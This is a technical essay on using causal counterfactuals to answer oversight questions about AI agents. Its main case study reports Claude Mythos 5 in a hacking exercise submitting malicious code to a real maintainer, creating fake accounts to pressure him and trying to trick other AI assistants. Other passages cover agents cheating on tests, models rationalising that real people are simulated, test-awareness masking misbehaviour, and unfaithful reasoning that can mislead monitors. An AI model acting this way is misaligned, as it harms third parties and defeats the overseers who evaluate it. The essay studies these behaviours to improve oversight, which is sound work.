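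In the diagram, backtracking replaces one of the background wires. The actual world still receives u, but the second world receives a new value u* from a box that takes u as input. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call this box the *backtracking conditional*, P<sub>B</sub>(u* | u). It usually gives higher probability to values close to u. Both worlds keep all their mechanisms, and a cap in the second world requires the warning to be present.

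Different boxes lead to different answers, as this example from the same paper shows. Let X = U<sub>X</sub>, Y = X + U<sub>Y</sub> and Z = X + Y + U<sub>Z</sub>. We observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the background values are 1, 1 and −1. If Y had been 3 by intervention, X would have stayed at 1 and Z would have been 3. With backtracking, something has to explain the increase in Y:

| What explains the change in Y | X | U<sub>Y</sub> | Z |
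|---|---|---|---|
| Only U<sub>Y</sub> changes | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Only U<sub>X</sub> changes | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Both change equally | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

If the backtracking conditional is a bell curve centered on the actual values, with equal variance for each background variable, the last row is the most likely.

Backtracking also does not depend on the full causal structure. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that, for a given backtracking conditional, two models give the same answers whenever they assign the same outcomes to every background value. For example, the answers are the same whether X copies U and Y copies X, or Y copies U and X copies Y, so backtracking alone cannot reveal whether X causes Y or Y causes X.

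Letting the whole background vary can introduce changes irrelevant to the question. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (de Aguas and Jullum, 2026) lets the modeller choose a *scope*, the set of background variables that may change, while the worlds share all the others. Too narrow a scope can make a question unanswerable. In the warning-software example, if only u may change, the task remains easy and no warning can appear. Adding task difficulty to the scope makes the question answerable.

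The scope determines what may change, but the modeller must also specify how likely each change is. De Aguas and Jullum point out that observations can show how background values are distributed but do not generally determine how to pair those values across worlds. They recommend varying the assumed pairing to see how much the answer changes, or reporting bounds when no single choice is defensible.

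## Which randomness to hold fixed in a language model

In the model of the coding agent, the hidden number u stood for everything the log left out. A language model seems to offer something better. Its network is a known deterministic function that takes the text so far and gives a probability for each possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. A *sampler* then picks one token at random, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The random numbers usually come from a program that computes them from a starting value, the *seed*. An engineer who logged the seed can reproduce the background variable and feed it into a second world. For a single token, the diagram looks like this:

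```
     T              T*
     |              |
 [sampler]      [sampler]
  |     |        |     |
[net]   |      [net]   |
  |     |        |     |
  X     |        X*    |
        |              |
        +------o-------+
               |
            [noise]
```

Here X is the original text and X* is the same text with a warning. The network determines both *net* boxes but not the *sampler* box. Many functions of the probabilities and the noise produce tokens at the right rates, but they give different counterfactuals.

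### Four answers from the same probabilities

Suppose the agent can cheat, ask for help or report failure, and announces its choice with a single token. Suppose also that the probabilities below are for one particular task, so the sampler is the only source of randomness.

| | Cheat | Ask for help | Report failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwarned | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Warned | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The run had no warning, and the agent cheated. Would it still have cheated with one?

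A simple sampler draws one number u between 0 and 1. It lays the outcomes end to end along that interval, each with a length equal to its probability, and picks the one that contains u. If the outcomes are ordered cheat, ask, report, the agent cheats without a warning when u is below 0.6 and with a warning when u is below 0.5. If the agent cheated without a warning, the probability that it would also have cheated with one, given the same u, is 0.5 / 0.6 = 5/6.

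If the actions are ordered ask, cheat, report, cheating covers the interval from 0.1 to 0.7 without a warning and from 0.3 to 0.8 with one. The two intervals overlap from 0.3 to 0.7, so the answer is 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3. In a real model, the order might come from the numbering of the vocabulary, which has nothing to do with the agent's conduct.

A second world with a fresh seed shares no randomness with the first, so the answer is the ordinary rate for warned runs, 1/2. The fourth method, shared Gumbel noise, gives 50/63.

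| Sampler | Still cheats | Would have asked | Would have reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number, order cheat, ask, report | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| One number, order ask, cheat, report | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Shared Gumbel noise | 50/63 | 13/63 | 0 |
| Fresh seed | 1/2 | 3/10 | 1/5 |

All four samplers produce the same rates.

### Gumbel noise

Some orders give strange results. In the order cheat, report, ask, a run with u between 0.5 and 0.6 cheats without a warning and reports failure with one, even though the warning cuts the probability of reporting by a third and that of cheating by only a sixth. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives a similar example with four outcomes and proposes a condition, *counterfactual stability*, that excludes such cases. Under this condition, the outcome can change from i to j only if the intervention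 multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than that of i. Here the factors are 5/6 for cheating, 3 for asking and 2/3 for reporting, so a run that cheated can change only to asking.

For each outcome, their sampler draws a separate uniform number u and computes the noise g = −log(−log u), which follows the *Gumbel distribution*. It adds g to the logarithm of the outcome's probability and picks the outcome with the highest score. When both worlds share the noise, the warning changes each score by the logarithm of that outcome's factor, which is −0.18 for cheating, +1.10 for asking and −0.41 for reporting. Reporting's score falls more than cheating's, so the warning cannot make reporting overtake cheating.

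To derive 50/63, let E = −log u. This is a random waiting time with an exponential distribution, and it exceeds t with probability e<sup>−t</sup>. Picking the highest score is the same as picking the lowest value of E/p, as in a race. For cheating to win both races, the waiting time for asking must exceed the one for cheating multiplied by 0.1/0.6 and also by 0.3/0.5. Only the larger ratio, 3/5, matters. For reporting the ratios are 0.3/0.6 and 0.2/0.5, and the larger is 1/2. Therefore

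P(cheats in both worlds) = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> e<sup>−t</sup> · e<sup>−3t/5</sup> · e<sup>−t/2</sup> dt = 1 / (1 + 3/5 + 1/2) = 10/21

Dividing by 0.6, the probability that an unwarned run cheats, gives 50/63, or 79%.

Stability alone does not single out this answer. Let x be the probability of cheating in both worlds. Under stability, runs that ask for help when unwarned must still ask when warned, and runs that stop cheating when warned must ask instead. To bring asking up to 0.3, x − 0.4 must change from reporting to asking, and to bring cheating up to 0.5, 0.5 − x must change from reporting to cheating. So x lies between 0.4 and 0.5, and the answer lies between 2/3 and 5/6. The two single-number samplers in the table give the ends of this range. The range is considerably narrower than the two-outcome range of 1/6 to 5/6, but only because we assumed stability.

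In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) give another reason to prefer Gumbel noise. If a sampler adds independent noise from the same distribution to each outcome's log-probability and picks the outcome with the highest total, only Gumbel noise produces the right probabilities when there are three or more outcomes. This form of sampler comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 theory of human choice, and Ravfogel and colleagues describe their use of it as an appeal to precedent.

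The Gumbel answer also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. If we merge asking and reporting into "does not cheat", with probabilities 0.4 and 0.5, the same calculation gives a probability of 1 / (1 + 1) = 1/2 for cheating in both worlds. The answer rises from 79% to 83%, although the agent has not changed.

### Recovering the noise from a text

Often nobody kept the noise. Ravfogel and colleagues show how to sample noise that fits an observed text, one token at a time:

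1. Draw the winning score. It follows a standard Gumbel distribution, whichever token won.
2. For every other token, draw a score from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's log-probability and cut off at the winning score.
3. Subtract each token's log-probability from its score. What is left is the noise.

Adding this noise to the log-probabilities in the other world gives the counterfactual token. Here are two possible draws for the run that cheated:

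| | Cheat | Ask | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draw, unwarned | 0.40 | −1.50 | −0.90 |
| First draw, warned | 0.22 | −0.40 | −1.31 |
| Second draw, unwarned | 0.40 | −0.20 | −0.90 |
| Second draw, warned | 0.22 | 0.90 | −1.31 |

In the first draw the agent still cheats, and in the second it asks for help. Over many draws, it cheats in 50 out of 63. If the engineer had logged the actual noise, there would be a single draw and the answer would be yes or no.

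### Replaying texts with the same noise

In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) log the noise by storing the state of the random number generator at each step, and recompute the noise when they need it. Storing the noise values themselves would take a lot of space, because each step has one for every token in a vocabulary of many thousands.

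The test used two open models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, which each answered 2,000 questions from a public collection of chats. In each answer, one random token in the first half and, separately, one in the second half was replaced, and the model then rewrote everything after the change. Across the resulting 4,000 texts per model, rewrites with the original noise stayed closer to the original wording than rewrites with fresh noise. Rewrites with a single-number sampler also stayed closer than those with fresh noise, but by a smaller margin than with the Gumbel sampler.

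Small edits could still have large effects. In one story, Captain Lyra finds a treasure island and loses everything. Changing the name to Maeve while keeping the same noise produces a story that begins with the same sentences but ends with the captain reunited with a lost love.

Ravfogel and colleagues edited the model instead of the text, using a method called MEMIT to make GPT2-XL place the Louvre in Rome. They then asked what the original model's sentences would have been if the edited model had produced them. For 500 continuations of unrelated Wikipedia sentences, the typical edit distance was 10–15%; a perfectly targeted edit would have changed nothing. They also took 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris. Only 54.6% of the counterfactual versions placed it in Rome, and other details changed too, such as who founded the museum and when.

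These experiments show that the method runs on real models and that shared noise preserves wording. They can't show that the counterfactuals are correct, because stability favours the original tokens by design. Chatzi and colleagues also used shared noise to look for bias. They had Llama invent 114 people with incomes, then changed each person's sex and regenerated the rest of the text. Most of the original men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most of the original women's stayed the same or rose, although the two groups had started with equal median incomes. Fresh noise would give the same average change, because that average depends only on how often each income occurs before and after the change, but the number of people whose income would have stayed exactly the same depends on the sampler.

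### What a logged seed leaves open

A real agent writes thousands of tokens, and its decision to cheat may come late. Chatzi and colleagues note that reusing a seed is not enough when the original and edited inputs differ in length. If the model resumes writing at the twelfth token, a restarted generator gives it the noise originally used for the first. Storing the generator's state at every position fixes this, but the noise can still become misaligned with the agent's decisions. If the warned agent opens its plan with one extra word, each later decision uses noise that originally settled a different one. When the choice of whether to cheat moves from position 200 to 201, the noise there has no connection with the original choice, and the answer falls from 79% to 50% even if the probabilities are the same as before.

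*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) uses a text game to illustrate a further difficulty with agents. An agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face the animal. Shared noise makes the agent more likely to pick "2" again, so an agent that was cautious with the bear becomes more likely to be reckless with the lion. If the second scene has an extra option, the original run contains no noise for it.

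Pona and colleagues therefore hold the meaning of an action fixed, using labels such as "cautious", and then look for an action with a suitable meaning in the new scene. They tested the method on 250 short biographies generated by GPT2-XL, after an intervention meant to change only the subject's gender. The most probable profession changed in 4% of cases, compared with 40% with shared token noise. However, the method conditions on the profession, so this result mainly shows that it works as intended. An overseer would have to decide whether to preserve the meaning "cheats", "edits the tests" or "takes shortcuts", and the merged outcomes above show that this choice can change the answer.

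The language model's seed also gives no information about the agent's surroundings, where web pages change and some tests fail at random. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, studied an agent that configures a 5G base station on an operator's instructions. The agent's own noise is recorded, but the noise in the 5G network has to be inferred. Using a simplified simulator, they trained a neural network to estimate that noise from the observed traffic, and then replayed the simulator with the agent's counterfactual actions.

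| Method | Error in throughput | Error in delay |
|---|---|---|
| Replay with inferred noise | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Fresh run on the "real" network | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Fresh run in the simulator | 0.33 | 0.60 |

These errors are averages over 100 test cases, and knowledge of the original episode roughly halved the error in throughput. Farzaneh and colleagues could check the estimates against the true answers because the "real" network was itself a program, which they could rerun with the same seed. Nobody could check the estimates for a physical network, because it can't be rerun with the same randomness.

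Another AI agent has its own network and sampler, so its operator could log the sampler's noise as well. But once the agent receives a different message, its replies also shift in position, and the mismatch spreads through the conversation.

For a human reply, we know neither the function that produced it nor the seed. The closest substitute is to treat the reply as if a language model had written it. McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) do this with student essays in *Gumbel Machine*. They recover noise under which a model would have written the essay, then run the model with the same noise and instructions to reach a different score. On one of two datasets, this produced versions that were closer to the original and better matched to the target score than three other methods did. On the other dataset, one of those methods stayed closer to the original but rarely hit the target.

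This is useful for teaching, but the noise is the model's, not the student's. The method also has a parameter that scales the noise to control similarity. At any setting other than 1, the output does not follow the model's own probabilities. Doubling the noise in the running example would lower the share of warned runs that cheat from 50% to 42%. An overseer who used the method to replay a user's approval of an agent's plan would learn how a stand-in for the user might have replied.

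### Asking only about rates

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, concludes that defining a counterfactual requires none of this machinery. On this view, we find out what a model would have written with a different prompt by running it again with that prompt. For the run that cheated, this gives 1/2.

This applies Beckers's earlier rule that responses to different inputs are independent. In a language model, every token depends on all the text before it, including the prompt. If the prompt changes, every later token has an input that did not actually occur, so under this rule the original output provides no information about what those tokens would be.

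Beckers has several objections to holding the noise fixed. If a sampler takes its seed from the clock, the answer to "what if the prompt had been different?" can change when we add "and it had been Wednesday instead of Tuesday", but few people who ask about a prompt mean to ask about the clock. Gumbel noise also introduces preferences that stability does not require. In one example with three outcomes, it changes the probabilities of two of them from the model's 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.35 and 0.65, although stability excludes neither. A bias towards the original output is also unhelpful to someone looking for a small change in the prompt that would have produced a very different result.

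For users who do want stability, Beckers proposes taking the ordinary probabilities, dropping the outcomes that stability excludes, and rescaling. In the running example this leaves cheating at 0.5 and asking at 0.3, so the answer is 5/8. That is below the range of 2/3 to 5/6 found earlier, because the rule does not produce a coupling. If we apply the rule to unwarned runs of all three kinds and average the results, we get a 41.5% rate of asking for help with a warning, but the true rate is 30%. The rule may still be useful for generating similar texts, but an overseer should not add up its answers over many runs.

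A plain rerun is easier to justify here than it was for the coding agent's log, where the answer depended on which causes the causal model left out. The output of a single call to a language model depends only on the complete text, the network's weights and the sampler. But the rerun has to use that complete text. The 50% rate in the original log averaged over hard and easy tasks, while the agent would cheat in 80% of reruns of a hard task. The prompt and files already contain much of what we seemed to learn about the run from the fact that it cheated. The rest is the sampler's randomness, and an operator deciding whether to add warnings has no reason to care what one particular set of random numbers would have produced.

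Shared noise is still useful for measuring the rates themselves. Suppose an engineer estimates the effect of warnings from pairs of runs, one with a warning and one without. With fresh seeds, the difference in cheating within a pair has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.49. With shared Gumbel noise, the two runs agree more often and the variance falls to 0.14, so fresh seeds require about 3.6 times as many pairs for the same precision. The estimate is right on average with either method. The advantage of shared noise shrinks as the two texts become misaligned.

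Individual counterfactuals can also help people decide which cases to examine. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and trained a treatment policy on records that omitted blood sugar and diabetes. Standard estimates rated the new policy above the existing one, although it was worse. The counterfactuals were just as optimistic, but they identified the 10% of patients who had died and were predicted to have lived under the new policy. For one of these patients, the full record showed that this prediction was wrong and revealed the policy's flaw: it would have stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low.

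## Oversight questions written as causal queries

A question about an AI system becomes a causal query once the asker has named the variables, the worlds, the intervention in each world, the known facts and the output. Here are five questions that overseers ask:

| Question | Worlds and interventions | Known facts | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the agent still have attacked if its notes had been clearer? | The original run, and a run with edited notes | The agent attacked in the original run | Conduct with the edited notes |
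| Would it act differently if it took the situation as real? | The test as it happened, and the same test with the belief set to "real" | Conduct in the test | Conduct with that belief |
| Did the written reasoning carry the effect of a hint? | A run with the hint, and a run without it that receives the first run's reasoning | None | The answer in the second run |
| Did an action do harm? | The actual course of events, and one with a default action | The action and its outcome | The outcome under the default |
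| Would an informed overseer have approved? | The actual review, and a review of the full record | The overseer approved | The verdict in the second review |

Filling in a row is quick, but drawing the diagram takes longer because every wire needs a source, which the wording of the question often doesn't specify.

### Replaying an incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project, created fake accounts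 to pressure the maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that run from the point where the model was about to submit the code. On a long task, an agent periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary, because the full record no longer fits in its input. The researchers edited the model's summary, first removing words such as "persona", which wrongly described real people as part of the exercise, and then adding up to 16 clarifications. One stated that the accounts were not among the authorised targets. They tested nine different numbers of clarifications, from 0 to 16, with 25 replays for each. Each replay lasted up to 50 turns, and a simulator without internet access made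 up the responses to the model's commands.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays that had all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 replays.

It is tempting to read these figures as what the original run would have done with better notes. That question has the following diagram, where A* is the agent's conduct with the edited notes and u is the randomness that the notes leave out:

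```
                       A*
                       |
.......................|.........
:    (attacks)         |        :
:        |             |        :
:   [    f    ]   [    f    ]   :
:     |     |       |     |     :
:  [notes]  |   [edited]  |     :
:           +------o------+     :
:                  |            :
:                 [u]           :
.................................
```

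A replay contains only the right half of the diagram. It has no cap and draws a new u each time, so it estimates P(attack | do(edited notes)), the effect of an intervention.

The two answers can differ, but the attack rates limit how much. The bounds for the coding agent apply here too: max(0, p + q − 1)/p and min(p, q)/p, where p and q are now the probabilities of an attack with the original and the edited notes. Mythos 5's attack rate stayed the same however many clarifications the notes contained, so p and q are both close to 1, and so are both bounds. 25 attacks in 25 replays do not prove a rate of exactly 100%, but even if both true rates were 89%, about the lowest rate plausible given that result, the answer would be at least about 88%. For the instruction not to attack, q is about 12%, and with p close to 1 the answer for the original run is about 12% too, so the choice of coupling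 hardly matters in either case.

The point at which the replays start matters. When runs started from the beginning of the exercise, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in only 21% of them. Suppose that an instruction at the beginning would have reduced this to 5%. Then the probability that a run that went wrong would still have gone wrong with the instruction could be anything from 0 to 24%. The researchers instead started the replays just before the attack, which kept most of what had led up to it, so little could still vary by chance.

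The asker also has to decide what may differ between the two f boxes. In the diagram they are the same function, which includes how the internet responds, but in the replays a simulator gives the responses. Mythos 5 considered whether its tool results were simulated in only 9% of replays, so such doubts probably had a limited effect on its conduct, but the simulator may still have responded in ways the real internet would not.

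The intervention also needs a precise description. The clarifications appeared in the model's own summary, as if it had found the information earlier in its work. Järviniemi and colleagues note that instructions about scope would more often come from the developer or the user. A model might give the same sentence more weight coming from them, so 3 attacks in 25 is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would disobey a user. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it, and a model that stopped usually left its earlier actions against the maintainer in place. An overseer who wanted to know whether the model repaired the damage would have to define a different output.

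### Asking the model separately

The researchers also gave the model the same edited summaries and asked it about the maintainer instead of letting it continue. With more than about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. In the same comparison across seven models, six frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said the attack would harm real people.

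In the causal notation, telling the model to carry on and asking it a question are two different interventions on what follows the summary. No run in this comparison contains both the answer and the attack. If a model attacked in 50% of replays and acknowledged the harm in 60% of interviews, the share of cases in which it would do both could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. The study avoids this problem because one of the two rates was always high. Mythos 5 attacked consistently, and the models in the comparison consistently acknowledged the harm once the notes made the situation clear.

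Asking a model about harm can also raise a consideration that was often missing from its reasoning during the task. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the replays in which it attacked included any reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The wording of the question also matters. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

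### Whether the model took the situation as real

Overseers who see bad conduct in a test want to know whether the model would have acted the same way if it had taken the situation as real. As with the coding agent's belief that someone is watching, nobody has identified the box that an intervention would have to replace. The clarifications changed the *evidence* about the maintainer, and at least two causal models fit what followed:

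- The clarifications convinced Mythos 5 that the maintainer was real, and this made no difference to what it did.
- While working on the task, Mythos 5 never came to treat the maintainer as real. If it had, it would have stopped.

The interviews support the first model only if the belief expressed in them is the one that guides the AI during the task. Järviniemi and colleagues doubt that the two settings work alike. They suggest that Mythos 5 engages in "motivated reasoning", which reaches whatever conclusion makes the current plan acceptable. They list 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all for the view that the maintainer was simulated. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants.

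In another experiment, the researchers interrupted the 25 replays that had 16 clarifications, asking Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. The longer the attack had gone on, the more often Mythos 5 said that the maintainer was simulated. If the attack encourages this belief, the belief and the attack influence each other, and a diagram needs a separate belief wire for every turn.

"Taking the situation as real" can also mean two things. A model may suspect that the websites and tools around it are simulated, so an attack might seem harmless to it and the test can exaggerate the danger. Or it may suspect that someone is testing its alignment, so it might behave better than usual and the test can hide the danger.

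Järviniemi and colleagues measured both suspicions in a larger evaluation with 100 invented hacking exercises and eight models. The share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider varied widely:

| Developer | Model | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
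| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Anthropic's newer models attacked less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to alignment.

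One can work out how much the rates alone reveal. Let s be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test. Removing the suspicion changes nothing in the other runs, but it could have any effect in these. Therefore

P(attack and no suspicion) ≤ P(attack | do(no suspicion)) ≤ P(attack and no suspicion) + s

Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. If it suspected a test only in those runs, its attack rate without suspicion would be between 58% and 62%, so suspicion barely affects the result. But when asked afterwards about the purpose of the exercise, it said it was an alignment test in 45% of cases. If it had silently suspected this during those runs, the range would be 15% to 100%. The width of the range depends almost entirely on which measurement we use for the suspicion wire.

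For a model that never attacks but suspects a test in 90% of runs, the same formula gives a range of 0 to 90%. Such a model's good conduct is very weak evidence of what it would do if it suspected nothing.

GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. The corresponding range for how it would behave without that belief is 0 to 100%, and Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of their main analysis of the incident for a similar reason. They still advise evaluators to count bad conduct as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 made that claim about a real person, and OpenAI found such suspicions in 0.76% of deployment traffic from its own staff. A model that behaves badly whenever it believes nothing is real can therefore do harm outside a test.

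To narrow the ranges, researchers need a way to set the suspicion. They could rewrite the model's reasoning or change the activity inside its network, but they would have to show that this changed the suspicion itself and little else.

### Whether the written reasoning carried the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers read it to find out why the model did what it did. In a common check, a researcher asks a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to option B, and looks at how the answer and the reasoning change.

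Let X be the prompt, with or without the hint, R the reasoning and Y the answer. The hint can influence the answer through the reasoning, but also directly, because it is still in the model's input when the model writes its answer. Suppose these are the rates:

| Prompt | Reasoning argues for B | Answers B after such reasoning | Answers B after other reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 20% | 90% | 5% |
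| Hint | 50% | 95% | 45% |

The model answers B in 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 22% of runs without the hint and in 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 70% of runs with it. The *mediated effect* is the part of this increase that would occur if the hint changed only the reasoning. To find it, we keep the prompt without the hint but use the reasoning the model would have written with the hint. The model then answers B with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 47.5%, so the mediated effect is 25.5 of the 48 percentage points.

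This is a *nested counterfactual*, written Y<sub>x, R<sub>x′</sub></sub>. The intervention in one world sets R to whatever value another world produces. The diagram has a wire that runs from the world with the hint into the world without it:

```
            Y
            |
       [  answer  ]
        |        |
        |    [reasons]
        |        |
    [no hint] [hint]
```

Such diagrams are easy to draw, but they fall outside Lorenz and Tull's definition of a counterfactual, because it lets worlds share only background variables and lets interventions only set fixed values. Their *id-cf* procedure takes those fixed values as input, so it does not accept nested queries either. Lorenz and Tull mention extra connections between worlds as a possible extension.

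For finitely many values, there is a way around this. We can cut the connecting wire and add up the results for every value r that it might carry:

P(Y<sub>x, R<sub>x′</sub></sub> = y) = Σ<sub>r</sub> P(Y<sub>x, r</sub> = y, R<sub>x′</sub> = r)

Each term needs only an ordinary parallel worlds model. One world has prompt x and an intervention that sets the reasoning to r. The other has prompt x′, and a cap checks that its reasoning is r. The sum is not a counterfactual in Lorenz and Tull's sense, but calculating it requires no new kind of diagram.

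With a language model, an overseer can estimate the result by experiment. If the sampler uses fresh randomness for every token, the noise behind the reasoning is independent of the noise behind the answer, and each term becomes P(y | do(x, r)) · P(r | do(x′)). The overseer can therefore collect reasoning from runs with the hint, paste it after prompts without the hint, and let the model answer. This estimates the average effect without assuming anything about couplings. For a particular run that answered B, the *answer* box would appear in two worlds with the same noise, and the choice of sampler would matter again.

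The asker still has to choose which prompt to hold fixed. We could instead keep the hint and swap in the reasoning from runs without it. The model would then answer B in 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 55% of runs, so the change in reasoning accounts for only 70 − 55 = 15 points. That is 31% of the effect, compared with 53% by the first calculation. Both figures are correct; they differ because the hint makes the answer less dependent on the reasoning. In practice, pasted reasoning may also refer to a hint that is no longer in the prompt, and the model may react to the mismatch.

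Published hint experiments usually measure how often a model discloses a hint, rather than how much of the hint's effect is mediated by the model's reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) selected cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer to the one it suggested, and checked whether the reasoning acknowledged using the hint. On average, it did in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. A model that never mentions the hint might still construct a false argument for the suggested answer and then follow it, so that the hint's whole effect passes through the reasoning without being disclosed. Another model might mention the hint in reasoning that has no influence on its answer. An overseer needs disclosure to catch bad motives by reading the reasoning, but needs a large mediated effect to prevent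 bad answers by correcting it.

Overseers may not see R. Some developers show only a summary that a second model writes, which adds a box between the reasoning and the reader. When Järviniemi and colleagues ran their replays with summarised reasoning, between 15% and 45% of the transcripts, depending on the model, contained refusals to continue. They interpret these as refusals by the summarising model, so a reader who took them for the agent's words would have misunderstood why it acted.

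### Harm relative to a default

To say that an agent's action did harm is usually to say that things would have gone better without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual Harm*, turn this into a definition. Let a be the action, y its outcome, ā a default action, and U a measure of how good an outcome is. In simplified form,

harm = E[max(0, U(Y<sub>ā</sub>) − U(y)) | a, y]

The facts are the action and its outcome, and the output is Y<sub>ā</sub>, the outcome in a second world where an intervention sets the action to the default. Because of the maximum, a gain in one case does not cancel a loss in another. Benefit is defined the same way, with the two utilities exchanged.

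Suppose a maintenance agent installs updates on servers. A server fails in 10% of cases after an update and in 20% of cases without one. Score a working server as 1 and a failed one as 0, and let b be the share of servers that would fail either way. The update then harms a share of 0.1 − b and benefits a share of 0.2 − b. Their difference is always 0.1, the average improvement, but b can be anything from 0 to 0.1:

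| | Expected harm | Expected benefit | Chance that the update was to blame when an updated server fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The update never breaks a working server | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Outcomes are independent | 0.08 | 0.18 | 80% |
| No server fails either way | 0.10 | 0.20 | 100% |

All three rows fit any trial of the updates, so an investigator with only these rates cannot say who is to blame for a particular failed server. The difference between the rows also affects decisions. Richens and colleagues propose that an agent should subtract a penalty for harm from its expected utility. With a penalty of twice the expected harm, the update scores 0.9 in the first row, 0.74 in the second and 0.7 in the third, while leaving the server alone scores 0.8. A cautious agent would therefore install the update only if it had reason to believe updates rarely break working servers.

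The choice of default can also decide the result. If a technician would usually install a better update by hand, leaving only 5% of servers failing, the agent's update makes matters worse on average, although it is better than doing nothing. A default can also excuse an action that seems plainly harmful. Suppose two agents are about to delete a user's files, and the first acts a second earlier. If it had done nothing, the second would have deleted the files anyway, so the definition attributes no harm to the first. To avoid this, the asker would have to choose a default in which neither agent deletes anything, which amounts to judging them together.

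In the AISI incident, the facts include the outcome. Since the attack failed, a default without the attack would have led to nearly the same result, so the definition gives a harm of about zero, apart from the trouble caused to the maintainer. Overseers may still consider the attempt serious. To express that, they should leave the outcome out of the facts and calculate the expected harm by averaging over what might have happened when the model acted. An incident report that rates severity by realised harm therefore measures something different from one that rates it by expected harm.

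### What an informed overseer would have approved

Agents often ask for approval before they do something risky, and the overseer may know only what the agent has reported. A better standard is whether the overseer would have approved after seeing the full record. Let I be the information given to the overseer and V the verdict. In the actual world, I is the agent's report and V is "approve". In the counterfactual world, an intervention sets I to the full record.

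Suppose reviewers approve 90% of actions after reading the agent's reports and 30% after reading full records of similar actions. Of the actions they approved from reports, they would also have approved between (0.9 + 0.3 − 1)/0.9 = 22% and 0.3/0.9 = 33% from the full record. At least two-thirds of the approvals therefore depended on what the reports left out. The range is narrow because reviewers approve almost every action when they read only the report, so learning that they approved a particular one adds little information.

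Showing the full record to the same reviewer afterwards would be a different experiment, because someone who has already approved an action may be reluctant to admit a mistake. Giving the report and the record to separate groups of reviewers is safer.

The asker also has to decide what goes into the record. If it includes the consequences, a reasonable gamble that failed will look like a bad decision. If it includes everything the agent knew at the time, it may run to thousands of pages, and the verdict will depend on how much time the reviewer has to read them. Whether the record should include the agent's own reasoning is less obvious. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic found in a separate incident that its monitor would probably have missed the misconduct, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified. In their own study, they gave another model,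 Opus 5, only the commands and responses from the 25 replays with 16 clarifications. Opus 5 therefore had less information than a reviewer who could read everything, but the agent's arguments could not sway it. Asked whether the commands and responses were evidence that the maintainer belonged to the exercise, it found evidence against this in 18 replays, no evidence either way in 6, and evidence for it in only 1.

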